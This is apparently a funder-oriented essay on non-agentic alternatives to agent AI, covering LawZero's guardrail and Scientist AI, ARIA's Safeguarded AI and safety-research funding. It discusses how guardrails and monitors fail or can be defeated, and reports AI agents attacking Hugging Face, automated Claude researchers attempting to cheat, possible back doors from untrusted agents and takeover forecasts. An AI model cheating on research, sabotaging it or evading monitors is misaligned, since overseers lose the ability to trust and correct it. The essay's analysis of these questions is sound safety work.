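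When Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, he told TIME that people do not need agents to enjoy the benefits of AI. He was thinking mainly of science. Rob Wiblin, interviewing him for 80,000 Hours in April 2026, suggested that banks and armed forces might also buy a less capable system if it was less likely to do something disastrous. Bengio agreed that early versions of Scientist AI would probably go to such buyers. But the same buyer may choose a predictor for one job and an agent for another. A bank can wait for a person to read a forecast before it approves a large loan, but its trading desk can't wait that long before each trade.

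Bengio does not expect reliability alone to win over the market. He called the pressure to automate work and cut costs "irresistible" (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest risks*).

Replacing agents with non-agentic programs reduces the risk more if the danger grows with the number of agents in use. If 100,000 agents each had a one in a million chance per year of starting a catastrophe, the total risk would be 9.5 per cent a year. Replacing a fifth of them would lower it to 7.7 per cent. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in testing at OpenAI, and they would have been there whatever OpenAI's customers had bought. If most of the danger comes from a developer's newest, unreleased agents, replacement helps only indirectly, by leaving the developer with less money to build them.

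A funder could also wrongly assume that a popular alternative is replacing agents. Without AlphaFold, most biologists would have measured protein shapes in a laboratory or not known them, so few of them used it in place of an agent. A popular program can also create demand for agents. Once the hospital trusts the forecasts, it may want software that acts on them.

### A guardrail for other people's agents

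A guardrail reduces risk without requiring anyone to give up agents, because it blocks only the actions it rates as too dangerous. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the guardrail's predictor to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. A guardrail is useful only if there are agents to check, so the adviser's certainty that agents are coming is a reason to fund it.

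Rules about harm are often ambiguous, so *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes that the guardrail consider every plausible reading of a rule and block an action that is too likely to break any of them. For example, a rule against damaging a customer's property may leave it unclear whether old emails count as property. The guardrail would then stop an agent from deleting them. A simpler program with narrower powers could take over, or a person could decide what to do. During the agent's training, developers could also use the predictor to find situations in which the agent was likely to cause harm.

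Guardrails miss some harmful actions and block some harmless ones. Because harmful actions are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber correct ones. In an invented example, a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its guardrail catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly stops 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Actions per day | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
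| Proposed | 10 | 999,990 |
| Stopped | 9.5 | about 1,000 |
| Allowed | 0.5 | about 998,990 |

Only about one alarm in 106 is real. If an employee needs five minutes to check each alarm, the checks take 84 hours a day, which would require eleven people on eight-hour shifts. The company could save their wages by leaving every stopped action blocked, and would lose only a thousandth of its harmless actions. But the losses are more serious in long tasks, because an agent that needs 2,000 harmless steps to finish a job has only a 14 per cent chance of getting through without a false alarm. The company would soon want to loosen the guardrail, which would let more harmful actions through.

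Even at the original setting, one harmful action gets through every two days. The company might accept this if the worst an agent could do was delete a backed-up file, but not if a single action could shut down a power grid. Whether the guardrail is good enough therefore depends on how much harm one action by the agent could do.

The figure of 9.5 harmful actions a day also overstates what a grant for the guardrail would achieve, because companies already monitor their agents. Suppose an existing monitor catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions. If the guardrail's mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, it will catch the remaining one 95 per cent of the time, so the grant prevents 0.95 harmful actions a day on average. If the two tend to miss the same actions, the grant may prevent only 0.5. A funder should therefore care more about how often the guardrail catches what existing monitors miss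 than about its overall score.

### How smart must the guardrail be?

Bengio has given more than one answer to this question. In a June 2025 interview with The Guardian, quoted by TRT World, he said it was important that the guardrail "be at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. If this means equal ability in everything, only an organisation with a frontier developer's budget could build such a guardrail.

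By April 2026 he thought a guardrail would need less computing than the agent, because it specialises in predicting harm. He still warned that a monitor less smart than the agent could fail. Both can be true if recognising harm takes less skill than planning the action. This is the case when an agent is about to delete a database, because the guardrail only has to know what the command does and whether anybody needs the data. It may not be the case when an agent proposes 10,000 lines of new code, since finding a dangerous flaw can take as much skill as writing the code.

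Bengio says the companies' own monitors have one of two weaknesses. Some are small networks trained to recognise particular kinds of harm, and a smarter agent may defeat them. Others are full-sized language models that can match the agent's ability but may share its faults. He compares a dishonest monitor to a prison guard whom the prisoners can corrupt. Wiblin had the impression that Anthropic used its Mythos model to monitor Mythos, because weaker models did the job less well. Wiblin thought a less intelligent monitor might still be worth having if it were built very differently, and Bengio agreed.

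This is the best argument for paying for a non-agentic guardrail when companies already have monitors, but it applies fully only to a predictor trained from scratch. LawZero's first guardrail is an adapted language model, so it may miss many of the same things as the language models it monitors. A funder could check this cheaply by having testers give the guardrail and the existing monitor the same set of known harmful actions, then count how many of the monitor's misses the guardrail caught.

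Bengio does not think any guardrail would hold forever against a system trained to defeat it. He calls that case "hopeless" because every neural network makes mistakes. The guardrail can reduce this danger by refusing when it is unsure, but he sees it mainly as a way to gain time for a better design.

The company must also want to use the guardrail. Wiblin estimated that a monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double the computing a developer needs, because the developer would have to train two models. Bengio thought this was about right. A smaller guardrail would need less computing, as would checking only the agent's riskier actions. But a company under pressure can switch the guardrail off or raise its threshold for blocking an action. Bengio told TIME that regulation would be necessary to make companies adopt safe practices.

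### Help with safety research

In 2012 Karnofsky hoped that, before anyone built an agent, a powerful tool would help people design a safe one. He was comparing researchers who had such a tool with researchers who didn't, but a funder in 2026 has to compare the tool with agents that can do some of the research themselves.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which its Claude models worked as automated safety researchers. For each of ten faults, such as deception, flattery and a tendency to reveal private information, Claude read the literature, proposed a way to retrain a small model, carried out the training and tested the result. It then tried to improve its method. Anthropic measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed. For example, a method that raised a model's score from 40 to 91 out of 100 would close 85 per cent of the gap.

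This was in fact Claude's average result for deception, and its results for the ten faults ranged from 26 to 96 per cent. Six experienced researchers who worked on deception closed 20 per cent of the gap on average. Claude's best method, however, beat the best human proposal by only 20 per cent. The researchers also had at most eight hours and could not revise their methods after seeing the results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run.

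*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the technical paper on the experiment, reports that the best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours it found a method that closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

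A non-agentic helper could suggest ideas for this kind of work, but the agents do not seem to have lacked ideas. The paper reports that starting the agents with human researchers' ideas did not improve their results. Most of Claude's proposals refined published methods, and 98 per cent of those for reducing flattery used the same technique, training a model on its own non-flattering answers. The agents gained more from trying many versions than from starting with a clever idea. A person who had to set up 150 attempts, at 20 minutes each, would spend 50 hours on setup alone. On problems with a clear score, agents have therefore probably surpassed the tool Karnofsky had in mind.

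An AI agent used for safety research may itself be unsafe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that an untrusted agent asked to help design a safer successor could hide a back door in the code. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that using an untrusted AI to design the next generation was "the most crazy, dangerous bet". A predictor with no goals would have no reason to sabotage the work.

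Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 records of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4 per cent. The company is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because the model's misbehaviour still tends to appear in its written reasoning, but it says this might not be true of future models. A non-agentic AI could help by checking the research, since a Claude model currently judges whether Claude's work is honest. The need for such checks may grow as companies use more agents at once. In another experiment, described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

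Sabotage is only one way automated safety research could fail. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes two others. Researchers and agents may recognize that they have found no way to make the next agent safe. Or they may produce a convincing solution with errors that nobody notices, and release the agent believing it is safe. The paper argues that the errors could go unnoticed even if every agent is honest, because much safety research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to judge.

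A non-agentic helper would not remove this last danger. It learns from data, and there are few established facts about how to control machines more intelligent than people. Its honest answer to many such questions would be a probability far from 0 and 100 per cent. That would still be useful if it stopped a developer from releasing an agent based on a bad argument, but the developer would have to accept uncertainty as a reason to wait.

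Both agents and tools also struggle with failures that nobody has thought to measure. Anthropic's agents worked on faults for which other researchers had already written tests. In September, Anthropic acknowledged in its assessment of the cybersecurity incidents involving its own models that its pre-release checks had not warned it of such serious misalignment. It has since added tests for the behaviour. A helper that could predict a new kind of failure before anybody had a test for it would be very valuable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes the even more ambitious proposal that scientists use Scientist AI to find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible. Nobody has yet shown that a non-agentic system can do either.

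For now, funders have a stronger case for paying for a system that checks safety research than for one that generates ideas. The checker could be a version of the guardrail that evaluates experiments and training code instead of an agent's commands. It would have to be ready soon, because the agents it would check are already at work.

### The core of a safer agent

Bengio now presents Scientist AI as a basis for building agents as well as an alternative to them. *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) already described non-agentic AI as a first step toward safe agents. In January 2026, he told Fortune that developers could build more capable systems on top of an honest predictor, then audit and constrain them (reported by Goldman). In the April interview, he described an agent that would use the predictor to choose and check its actions.

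This agent would have an advantage over an ordinary agent with a guardrail attached. If different companies train the agent and the guardrail, the agent may come to favour actions that the guardrail misjudges. Bengio would use a single network to choose actions and predict harm. Its developers could then train it to avoid actions whose harm it could not estimate reliably. This requires control over how the network does both tasks, so the method cannot make somebody else's finished agent safe.

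The plan assumes that agents will arrive and aims to change what kind they are. Customers would still get software that acts for them. Bengio thinks most companies would adopt a design that was both safe and competitive, and that they don't offer both now because they don't know how. If he is right, nobody has to persuade companies to give up the race. But the design has to be almost as good as its rivals at everything customers pay for, which is a stricter requirement than it would face on any other route.

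It is also the most expensive route. Bengio expects the agent to need about as much computing as the best existing models, which his nonprofit, LawZero, cannot afford. He hopes companies, governments or philanthropists will pay once smaller experiments have convinced them. LawZero would train small models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also retrain a large existing model and measure whether deception falls as training continues.

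Comparing abilities will be difficult. LawZero has found that most freely available models score lower after a little further training on anything, which Bengio takes as a sign that their developers prepared them for the tests. A lower score after LawZero's training might therefore mean only that the model had lost some of that preparation. Researchers would need fresh tests, or a second copy of the model given the same amount of ordinary training, before they could attribute the drop to the safer method.

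Bengio's safer agent may not be ready in time. He thinks the full agent might take "more years than months". Introducing the interview, Wiblin mentions critics who fear that Scientist AI will come too late, because the best models are improving so fast and cost so much to match. In September, Amodei forecast that a group of agents might be able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months. If Bengio and Amodei are both right, the first such agents will come before Bengio's. His design could still replace later ones if the early ones did no irreversible damage. He hopes the guardrail will gain the necessary time, so anyone who funds the safer agent is also betting on the guardrail, or on the companies pausing.

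A leading company may be reluctant to try an alternative method. Wiblin pointed out that if such a company moved a fifth of its staff to one that failed, it would fall behind its main competitor. A company that was already losing would risk less. Bengio found this plausible, but he would prefer a coalition of countries to fund the work, since governments have more reason to value safety for everyone. Countries such as Canada and Britain can hardly outspend the leading companies on the present method, but they might have a chance with a different one.

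### Making restraint cheaper

Bengio told TIME that a cure for cancer would not be worth having if another version of the same AI killed billions of people with biological weapons. A government might agree and still hesitate to restrict agents, because it would be giving up the cure. If scientists could find the cure with a system that never acts, the government would lose much less by restricting agents.

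Suppose a government values the benefits of a new generation of agents at 100 and the expected harm at 50. If it has no other source of the benefits, restricting the agents loses 100 to prevent 50, so the government allows them. If non-agentic systems can supply 60 of the 100, restriction loses only 40, so the government has reason to impose it even though the alternative is less useful than the agents.

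Whether this reduces the risk depends on the premise. The reduction is

Δ × *e* × *H*

where Δ is how much the alternative raises the chance that governments restrict agents, *e* is the share of the harm that a restriction would prevent, and *H* is the expected harm without one. If agents arrive at the same time and in the same numbers whatever governments do, *e* is zero and so is the whole product, however many diseases the alternative cures. A funder who fully accepts the premise must therefore give this route no credit. With Δ at 5 percentage points and *e* at 20 per cent, the expected harm falls by 1 per cent.

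*e* can be above zero even if the premise is true. Agents already exist, but a law could still delay more dangerous ones or keep them out of certain uses. The pauses of 2026 showed that developers can put off training by at least a few weeks. Such a law would have to bind enough developers, or the agents would come from those it didn't bind.

Bengio makes a related argument. If researchers could demonstrate an AI that was both safe and competitive, governments would find it easier to make every developer prove to independent scientists that its own system was safe, because they would no longer fear that the requirement would badly damage their national industry. This could reduce risk even if agents are certain to arrive, because the requirement would limit which agents developers may build. But the argument depends on a safe agent that can compete, so a very good medical tool would not be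 enough.

Even a successful alternative may not persuade the people who decide whether to restrict agents. Patients would gain from a cure found without agents, but a company that sells agents would lose sales under a restriction and would lobby against it. Armies are even harder to satisfy, because a tool that only makes forecasts cannot operate weapons. A government that fears a rival's autonomous weapons will not give up its own just because it has better medicines. The alternative must therefore provide the benefits that opponents of a restriction care about, before they have invested too much in agents to turn back.

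### The least careful developer

Most of the routes depend on developers who would use a safer design if they could. Bengio expects most companies to do so, but he also expects "some bad actors" who would not. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds people who underestimate the danger and people who accept it for profit. As Karnofsky argued in 2012, a developer that ignores existing safety methods will probably ignore a new one too.

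Suppose there are nine ordinary developers, each with a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and one careless developer with a 10 per cent chance. If the chances are independent, the total risk is

1 − 0.98⁹ × 0.90 = 25 per cent

If a safer design cuts each ordinary developer's risk to a tenth of its original level, the total falls to 11.6 per cent. If each ordinary developer's risk started at only 0.5 per cent, the same improvement would reduce the total from 14.0 to 10.4 per cent. The total cannot fall below 10 per cent in either case, because the careless developer's risk stays the same.

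This makes alternatives pointless only if ordinary developers contribute almost nothing to the risk, and the incidents of 2026 suggest they contribute more than that. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which has a large safety programme, and Anthropic's checks missed serious misalignment in its own models. Both companies are also close to the frontier, where the most capable agents appear first. A careless developer with weaker agents might be less dangerous for a time, but it could catch up or steal a better model.

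Replacing agents in offices and hospitals does little about the careless developer, who can carry on without those customers and won't voluntarily install a guardrail. But other people can still use the predictor to protect themselves. A company that hosts software could check what strangers upload before running it, and a bank could check unusual instructions before moving money, whoever had built the agent behind them. These defenders would see only the part of an attack that reached them, so they would have less information to work with than a guardrail with access to the agent's own records. The protection would also have to cover many possible targets instead of one developer.

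Safety research can reach a careless developer if the result is easy enough to apply. The method that Claude Sonnet 5 found for Opus 4.8 used just over 2,000 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. The company has also published the software it used to run the automated researchers. A developer unwilling to work on safety for months might still spend an afternoon on it, especially if its customers disliked being deceived. This would not work on somebody who wanted a dangerous agent.

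Laws can constrain developers who would not adopt an alternative voluntarily. A government could require a guardrail or a proof of safety, inspect the computers on which companies train large models, and punish companies that refuse to comply. An alternative helps if it makes the requirement affordable or shows that developers can meet it. But the law still has to be enforceable in the country where the careless developer works, and someone who believes agent AI will arrive anyway doubts that it would be.

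If neither law nor persuasion works, the remaining option is defence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that people might need a safe superintelligent agent to protect them from a rogue one, because treaties and regulations can't remove the danger entirely. An alternative could therefore reduce the risk even from a developer that never adopts it, by providing the core of a safer agent and the research that leads to it. The safer agent would have to be ready before the rogue one and strong enough to defeat it. Its owner would then have an agent capable of defeating any other, and Bengio told Fortune that LawZero had appointed its board partly to keep its work from becoming "a tool of domination".

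## What has money for alternatives bought, and what else could it buy?

LawZero is the best-funded nonprofit trying to build a general alternative to agent AI. Eighteen months after its launch, it has a mathematical design and a growing staff but no product.

LawZero started in June 2025 with 15 staff and nearly $30 million. *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025) lists Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn among its donors. Tallinn had told Karnofsky in 2011 that a tool AI would be unstable because anybody could connect it to a goal, but he evidently still thought one was worth funding.

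Bengio expected the launch money to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025), so it would have run out around now. He wanted to use it to demonstrate the method, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training a frontier-scale system, according to remarks quoted in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

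Canada and Germany agreed to fund Yoshua Bengio's alternative to agent AI before he had demonstrated it. In February 2026, Canada signed a letter of intent to support his lab, LawZero, which wanted to grow to more than 200 staff (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from the two governments for researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero could receive less than the full amount because the announced figure is a maximum, although BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes the money as secured.

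The commitment is about seven times the launch money. LawZero still has to decide what to sell. Its managers told The Logic in July that they saw several ways for customers to use their work and might build it into models from companies such as Cohere, a Canadian developer. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail.

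It is too early to call LawZero a failure, and agents have not made it obsolete. But its donors and the two governments have not seen a published experiment in which a complete Predictor is safer than an ordinary model and about as accurate.

A small version of that experiment would need surprisingly little computing. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens therefore needs

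6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹¹ = 1.2 × 10²² operations

A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 8,300 hours, which would cost $25,000 at a rental price of $3 an hour. Even if LawZero's method needed twenty times as much computing, ten such runs would cost $5 million, a sixth of the launch money. So the price of computing alone probably doesn't explain why nobody has seen the comparison. LawZero also had to work out the training method and the program that sorts facts from claims, which takes researchers' time.

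A funder could have offered enough money for the small comparison and promised to pay the rest once LawZero published the result, good or bad. Canada and Germany may have set a condition like this, although LawZero's announcement doesn't mention one.

### What the public money changes

The launch donors may have achieved a great deal if their gifts persuaded the governments to contribute. The governments' C$300 million is very roughly US$220 million. If the donors' $30 million raised the chance of getting that money by 50 percentage points, each donated dollar brought in almost four public dollars on average. But Bengio is the world's most cited living scientist, and the governments might have supported him without the gifts.

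A foundation that gave LawZero $1 million today would add less than half a per cent to the public commitment. The grant would probably have more effect if it paid for work that LawZero and the governments have less reason to fund, such as attempts by outside researchers to find dangerous Predictors.

Public funding for alternatives may have displaced little work on agent safety, because the money might never have gone to that work. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) lists LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation between two countries that want to depend less on foreign technology. Funding LawZero displaced safety research if the ministers would otherwise have paid for independent tests of agents, but not if they would have subsidised a domestic chatbot.

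LawZero's executive director, Sam Ramadori, told The Logic that his colleagues would open champagne if everybody else's models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's. That would be good for the world, but the donors could take credit only if LawZero had helped make those models safer.

### ARIA changes its mind

ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research, has run a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI since mid-2024. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to build the kind of proof-checked systems he and his colleagues had described in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. ARIA (2024) divided the work into three areas and opened the first call for proposals, offering £3.5 million for research on tools. It has since changed the other two areas almost completely.

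| Area | Original plan | What ARIA did |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Software for writing mathematical models and checking proofs | Enlarged it with the £18 million meant for machine learning |
| Machine learning | One £18 million grant for an organisation to develop AI that could use the tools | Cancelled the grant in November 2025 |
| Applications | Physical systems, such as power grids, with safety guarantees | Cancelled the next round and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects |

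The machine-learning grant most resembled an alternative to agent AI. ARIA had chosen Bengio as the programme's scientific director, and it wanted the winning organisation to have strict rules binding it to its safety mission. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why the agency gave up on the grant. Each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, the nonprofit evaluator, showed the same trend. He now expected general models to acquire many of the skills he needed without a specialised team. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues that they would probably select nobody. The agency's technology chief asked why they didn't just stop, and its chief executive soon agreed that they should.

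Dalrymple's reason differs from that of the foundation's adviser, who thinks an alternative is useless because it cannot prevent agents. Dalrymple still wanted AI that could write proofs, but he expected companies to supply it for free. ARIA funds only work that is unlikely to happen without its support, and the specialised team's work no longer met that test.

The premise did more damage to another part of the plan. ARIA had hoped to show that useful AI could come with mathematical guarantees, and so persuade countries to allow powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. Nora Ammann, who has taken over from Dalrymple as director, concludes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. She wants to make society more resilient instead. ARIA adds on its *Safeguarded AI* page that fast progress has disproved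 the hypothesis that dangerous general-purpose AI might not become openly available.

ARIA kept the part of the programme that works even if agents are widespread. The programme has changed from an alternative to agents into a way of checking their work. ARIA now designs its tools for "fleets of AI agents" that write software and prove it correct. People concentrate on the specification, because a proof is no help if the specification is wrong. One of the new projects aims to contain agents, and another to protect code on millions of Android devices. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, has yet to show that agents can write proofs for software as large as the programs people use every day.

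ARIA lost little money learning this lesson because it cancelled the £18 million grant before awarding it. Applicants lost the time they had put in, and the teams in the first round of projects on physical systems could finish their work but could no longer compete for a second round. Some of that work may still be useful. For example, one team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of what they do, and is now developing software with industrial partners.

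The agency could have learned even sooner by setting a test in 2024. It could have chosen a hundred proof-writing tasks, decided which score would make a specialised team unnecessary, and tried every new frontier model on them. METR's results gave the agency only indirect evidence, because they measure the length of software tasks AI can complete, not whether AI can prove software correct.

Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models on the open-source tools from ARIA's new plan, which would make agents better at formal reasoning. He calls the arrangement a "win-win" because better models would make the tools more useful, but it is also capability spillover. One advantage of training on these tools is that a proof checker is much harder for a model to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case, not just the ones somebody thought to test.

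### Ought and Conjecture

Two smaller organisations tried to keep an AI's reasoning in steps that people could follow. Ought, an American nonprofit, began by dividing hard questions into parts for different people to answer, and later had language models answer them. Open Philanthropy gave Ought about $3 million between 2018 and 2020. In 2023 Ought's AI research assistant, Elicit, became a separate company with $9 million from investors. Elicit finds scientific papers, extracts their results into tables and shows the passages they came from, so that scientists can check the results.

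Elicit uses Ought's method and has proved useful to scientists, but Ought also wanted to change how developers train AI. It hoped they would supervise how an AI reasons and stop rewarding it only for results. The leading companies instead made large gains by rewarding models for correct final answers, and they now sell agents that search the literature and write reports.

Ought could have tracked this for very little money. Suppose experts compared the answers its step-by-step method and an ordinary model gave to 200 questions, spending half an hour on each question. At $100 an hour, this would cost $10,000 for each major new model. The comparisons would show whether the method was keeping up, but not whether it was safer.

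Conjecture, a London company founded in 2022, proposed cognitive emulation, which meant building systems that reason in recognisably human steps and have only the abilities a task requires. Investors paid for most of this work, so charities spent little on it, but the company employed people who might otherwise have worked on the safety of agents. There is no well-known test in which one of these systems matched a frontier model at general work, so the idea remains unproven. A funder who likes it should ask for such a test on a few ordinary office jobs before paying for a complete system.

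### Where the rest of the money goes

A foundation that turned down all of these programmes could fund work to make agents safer, to test them, or to study what happens inside their neural networks (interpretability), as well as work on law and policy. Open Philanthropy (2025), since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical research alone. Its favourites included the study of jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safety training.

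Nobody has reliable accounts for the whole field. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) tried to list how much funding each line of work had received, but reported that this "proves to be hard". The most detailed totals come from EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale*, a machine-compiled wiki whose numbers are little better than guesses. It puts spending in 2025 at $400–700 million inside the leading AI companies, $150–250 million from philanthropists, $100–200 million from governments and $50–100 million in universities. If these figures are roughly right, Canada and Germany promised LawZero about as much as all philanthropists spend on AI safety in a year.

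The amounts are small compared with spending on AI itself. *A layman friendly summary of alignment research* estimates that worldwide funding for AI safety is less than 1 per cent of what frontier companies raise from venture capitalists each year, and about a five-hundredth of the cost of building their data centres.

Staff numbers are a little easier to find. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), an annual survey from Arb Research, lists papers and posts for each line of work. Its online database also has staff estimates, in full-time equivalents, for many of those lines of work.

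| Line of work | People | Outputs listed for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting models during training so that they behave well | Over 500 | 18 |
| Reverse-engineering neural networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Filters and monitors for models in use | Over 100 | 6 |
| Control: getting useful work from agents that may be hostile | 5–50 | 22 |
| Proof-checked systems | 10–100 | 5 |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 | 2 |

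The survey lists about 200 outputs on interpretability and 180 on testing across all its categories, but only seven on Scientist AI and proof-checked systems together. These counts are a poor guide to quality, and companies don't publish everything they learn.

The estimates are rough because the compilers used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry. A reader from AE Studio, a company in the survey, found that three titles listed for its work didn't exist, although the links were correct. The figure for Scientist AI also looks low, since LawZero had 15 staff at its launch and about 40 by July 2026. Some of them do other jobs, but probably not as many as three quarters.

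*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that 600 people worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on other AI safety work, such as governance and advocacy. Its figures for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the technical group grew by about 26 per cent a year and the other group by about 70 per cent. A commenter thought the analysis missed dozens of organisations. The *Shallow review* includes over 500 people who adjust models during training, which would leave fewer than 100 of the 600 for all other technical work, so the analysis must also define technical safety more narrowly than the review does.

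### Neglected, or too far behind?

Companies have a commercial reason to make agents safer, because customers don't want software that deletes their files. Companies already pay most of the people who do this work. Anthropic is moving more than twice as many employees to safety projects as LawZero had on its staff in July. If a foundation paid for ten more people to adjust models during training, the number of people doing that work would grow by 2 per cent at most, but ten more at LawZero would have increased its July staff by a quarter. If the two approaches are equally promising and the first people on a problem make the easiest discoveries, the ten at LawZero should achieve more.

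However, the foundation could fund work that companies don't already do. By the survey's estimate, no more than 50 people do research on control, so it is about as neglected as the alternatives. Companies also have little reason to pay outsiders for findings that could embarrass them. The case for funding reviews like the one in which METR and Redwood Research found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, instead of the alternatives, is much stronger than the case for funding another salary at a large company.

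A neglected programme may also be too small to succeed. A guardrail slightly too weak to interpret an agent's plans might miss nearly all the important ones. If a leading agent cost $5 billion to train, and a predictor needed a tenth of that to evaluate its actions, LawZero would need $500 million, and the public commitment would cover 44 per cent. If the cost of training the leading agent doubled every year, LawZero would need $2 billion after two years, and the same commitment would cover 11 per cent.

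But if a predictor needs only a hundredth as much, it costs $50 million now and $200 million in two years, which LawZero could barely afford. The argument therefore depends on how much weaker a guardrail can be than the agent it checks. Researchers could measure this by building predictors of several sizes, testing each on the same agents, and finding how small a predictor can be before it starts to miss harmful actions. The results would help a funder decide between a small programme and none, and would be useful to anyone who monitors agents.

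LawZero can avoid part of the gap by adapting existing models, which other developers have already paid to build. A funder who thinks the companies are too far ahead should therefore worry much more about the full Predictor, which LawZero has to train from scratch, than about the guardrail.

ARIA's experience suggests how a small programme can avoid competing with AI companies. ARIA stopped trying to develop its own capable AI and instead funded tools that any capable AI can use. These tools become more useful as the companies' AI improves, whereas a specialised model would have become less useful.

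### Do the same people and ideas serve both?

Yudkowsky claimed in 2012 that building a safe oracle and building a safe agent would need mostly the same people. If he was right, a grant for one also builds the workforce for the other. He had no data at the time, but some researchers' careers have since supported his claim. Evan Hubinger led the work on conditioned predictors, and the *Shallow review* database now lists him among Anthropic's safety researchers. Joar Skalse helped write the proposal for proof-checked systems and is also listed under reinforcement learning safety. Stuart Armstrong, who proposed scoring an oracle on hidden answers, is listed under adjusting models early in training.

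Three well-known researchers are a small and unusual sample. They can choose their projects more freely than most people, and nobody has counted those who worked on oracles and then left the field. A funder could learn more by asking everyone it supported three years ago what they do now.

The evidence about ideas is mixed too. ARIA's tools for writing and checking proofs remained useful after it dropped the specialised AI meant to use them. Bengio thinks he can extend his mathematics to agents, but he hasn't yet shown it. A program that sorts facts from claims would be less useful to a company that wanted to keep training models to imitate human text. Yudkowsky was also thinking of people who could foresee how a mathematical design would behave, whereas much of the work on agents now consists of training a model, testing it and trying again. An engineer who can run large experiments may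 move between the two fields more easily than a theorist.

Even if skills transfer well, they may transfer too late. Suppose a researcher spends two years on a predictor and learns half as much about agent safety as they would have by working on it directly. If they then switch to agent safety, the grant has set their work there back by one year instead of two. But if agents become dangerous after the first year, the researcher will still be working on the predictor and won't yet have applied those skills to agents. Amodei forecasts a possible takeover of the internet within 6 to 12 months, so a funder shouldn't rely heavily on what researchers might do in their next job.

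### Is money or talent scarcer?

LawZero now seems shorter of skilled people than of money. Even before the governments made their commitment, Ramadori wanted to grow from about 40 staff to 100 within a year. Sixty new researchers would equal a tenth of the technical safety workforce that *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted. Not all the new staff will be researchers, but LawZero could still take a noticeable number of people away from other safety work.

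How much valuable work is lost through these hires depends on where they come from. If LawZero recruits someone who would have tested agents at METR, those tests are lost, whereas a university researcher who would have worked on better image recognition is a gain for AI safety. BetaKit reports that many of LawZero's researchers have connections to Mila, the Quebec AI institute where it began, so it has probably drawn heavily on academia. A funder could ask LawZero to report its new employees' previous jobs, which would reveal more than its budget does about the work they gave up to join.

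EA Crux Project also concludes that money alone is not enough and that funders would have to train people. Beginners seem to be plentiful. A commenter on the 2025 *Shallow review* listed ways to help that were "not bottlenecked on admissions", which suggests that many training programmes turn applicants away. If so, the shortage is mainly of people experienced enough to lead a project or teach beginners, and another grant for salaries won't quickly produce them.

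Money is still scarce for anyone who needs to train large models, because having dedicated staff doesn't make computing cheaper. It may also be scarce for small groups of outside testers, because governments have less reason to present them as national champions. A foundation can often help a group of these testers more than it can help LawZero, even if it prefers LawZero's idea.

### MIRI turns to policy

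The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose technical research Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued about in 2012, no longer makes that research its priority. In 2020 it acknowledged that the research programme it began in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy first, communication with the public second and research third. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it wanted governments to agree to halt the development of AI more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made this case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

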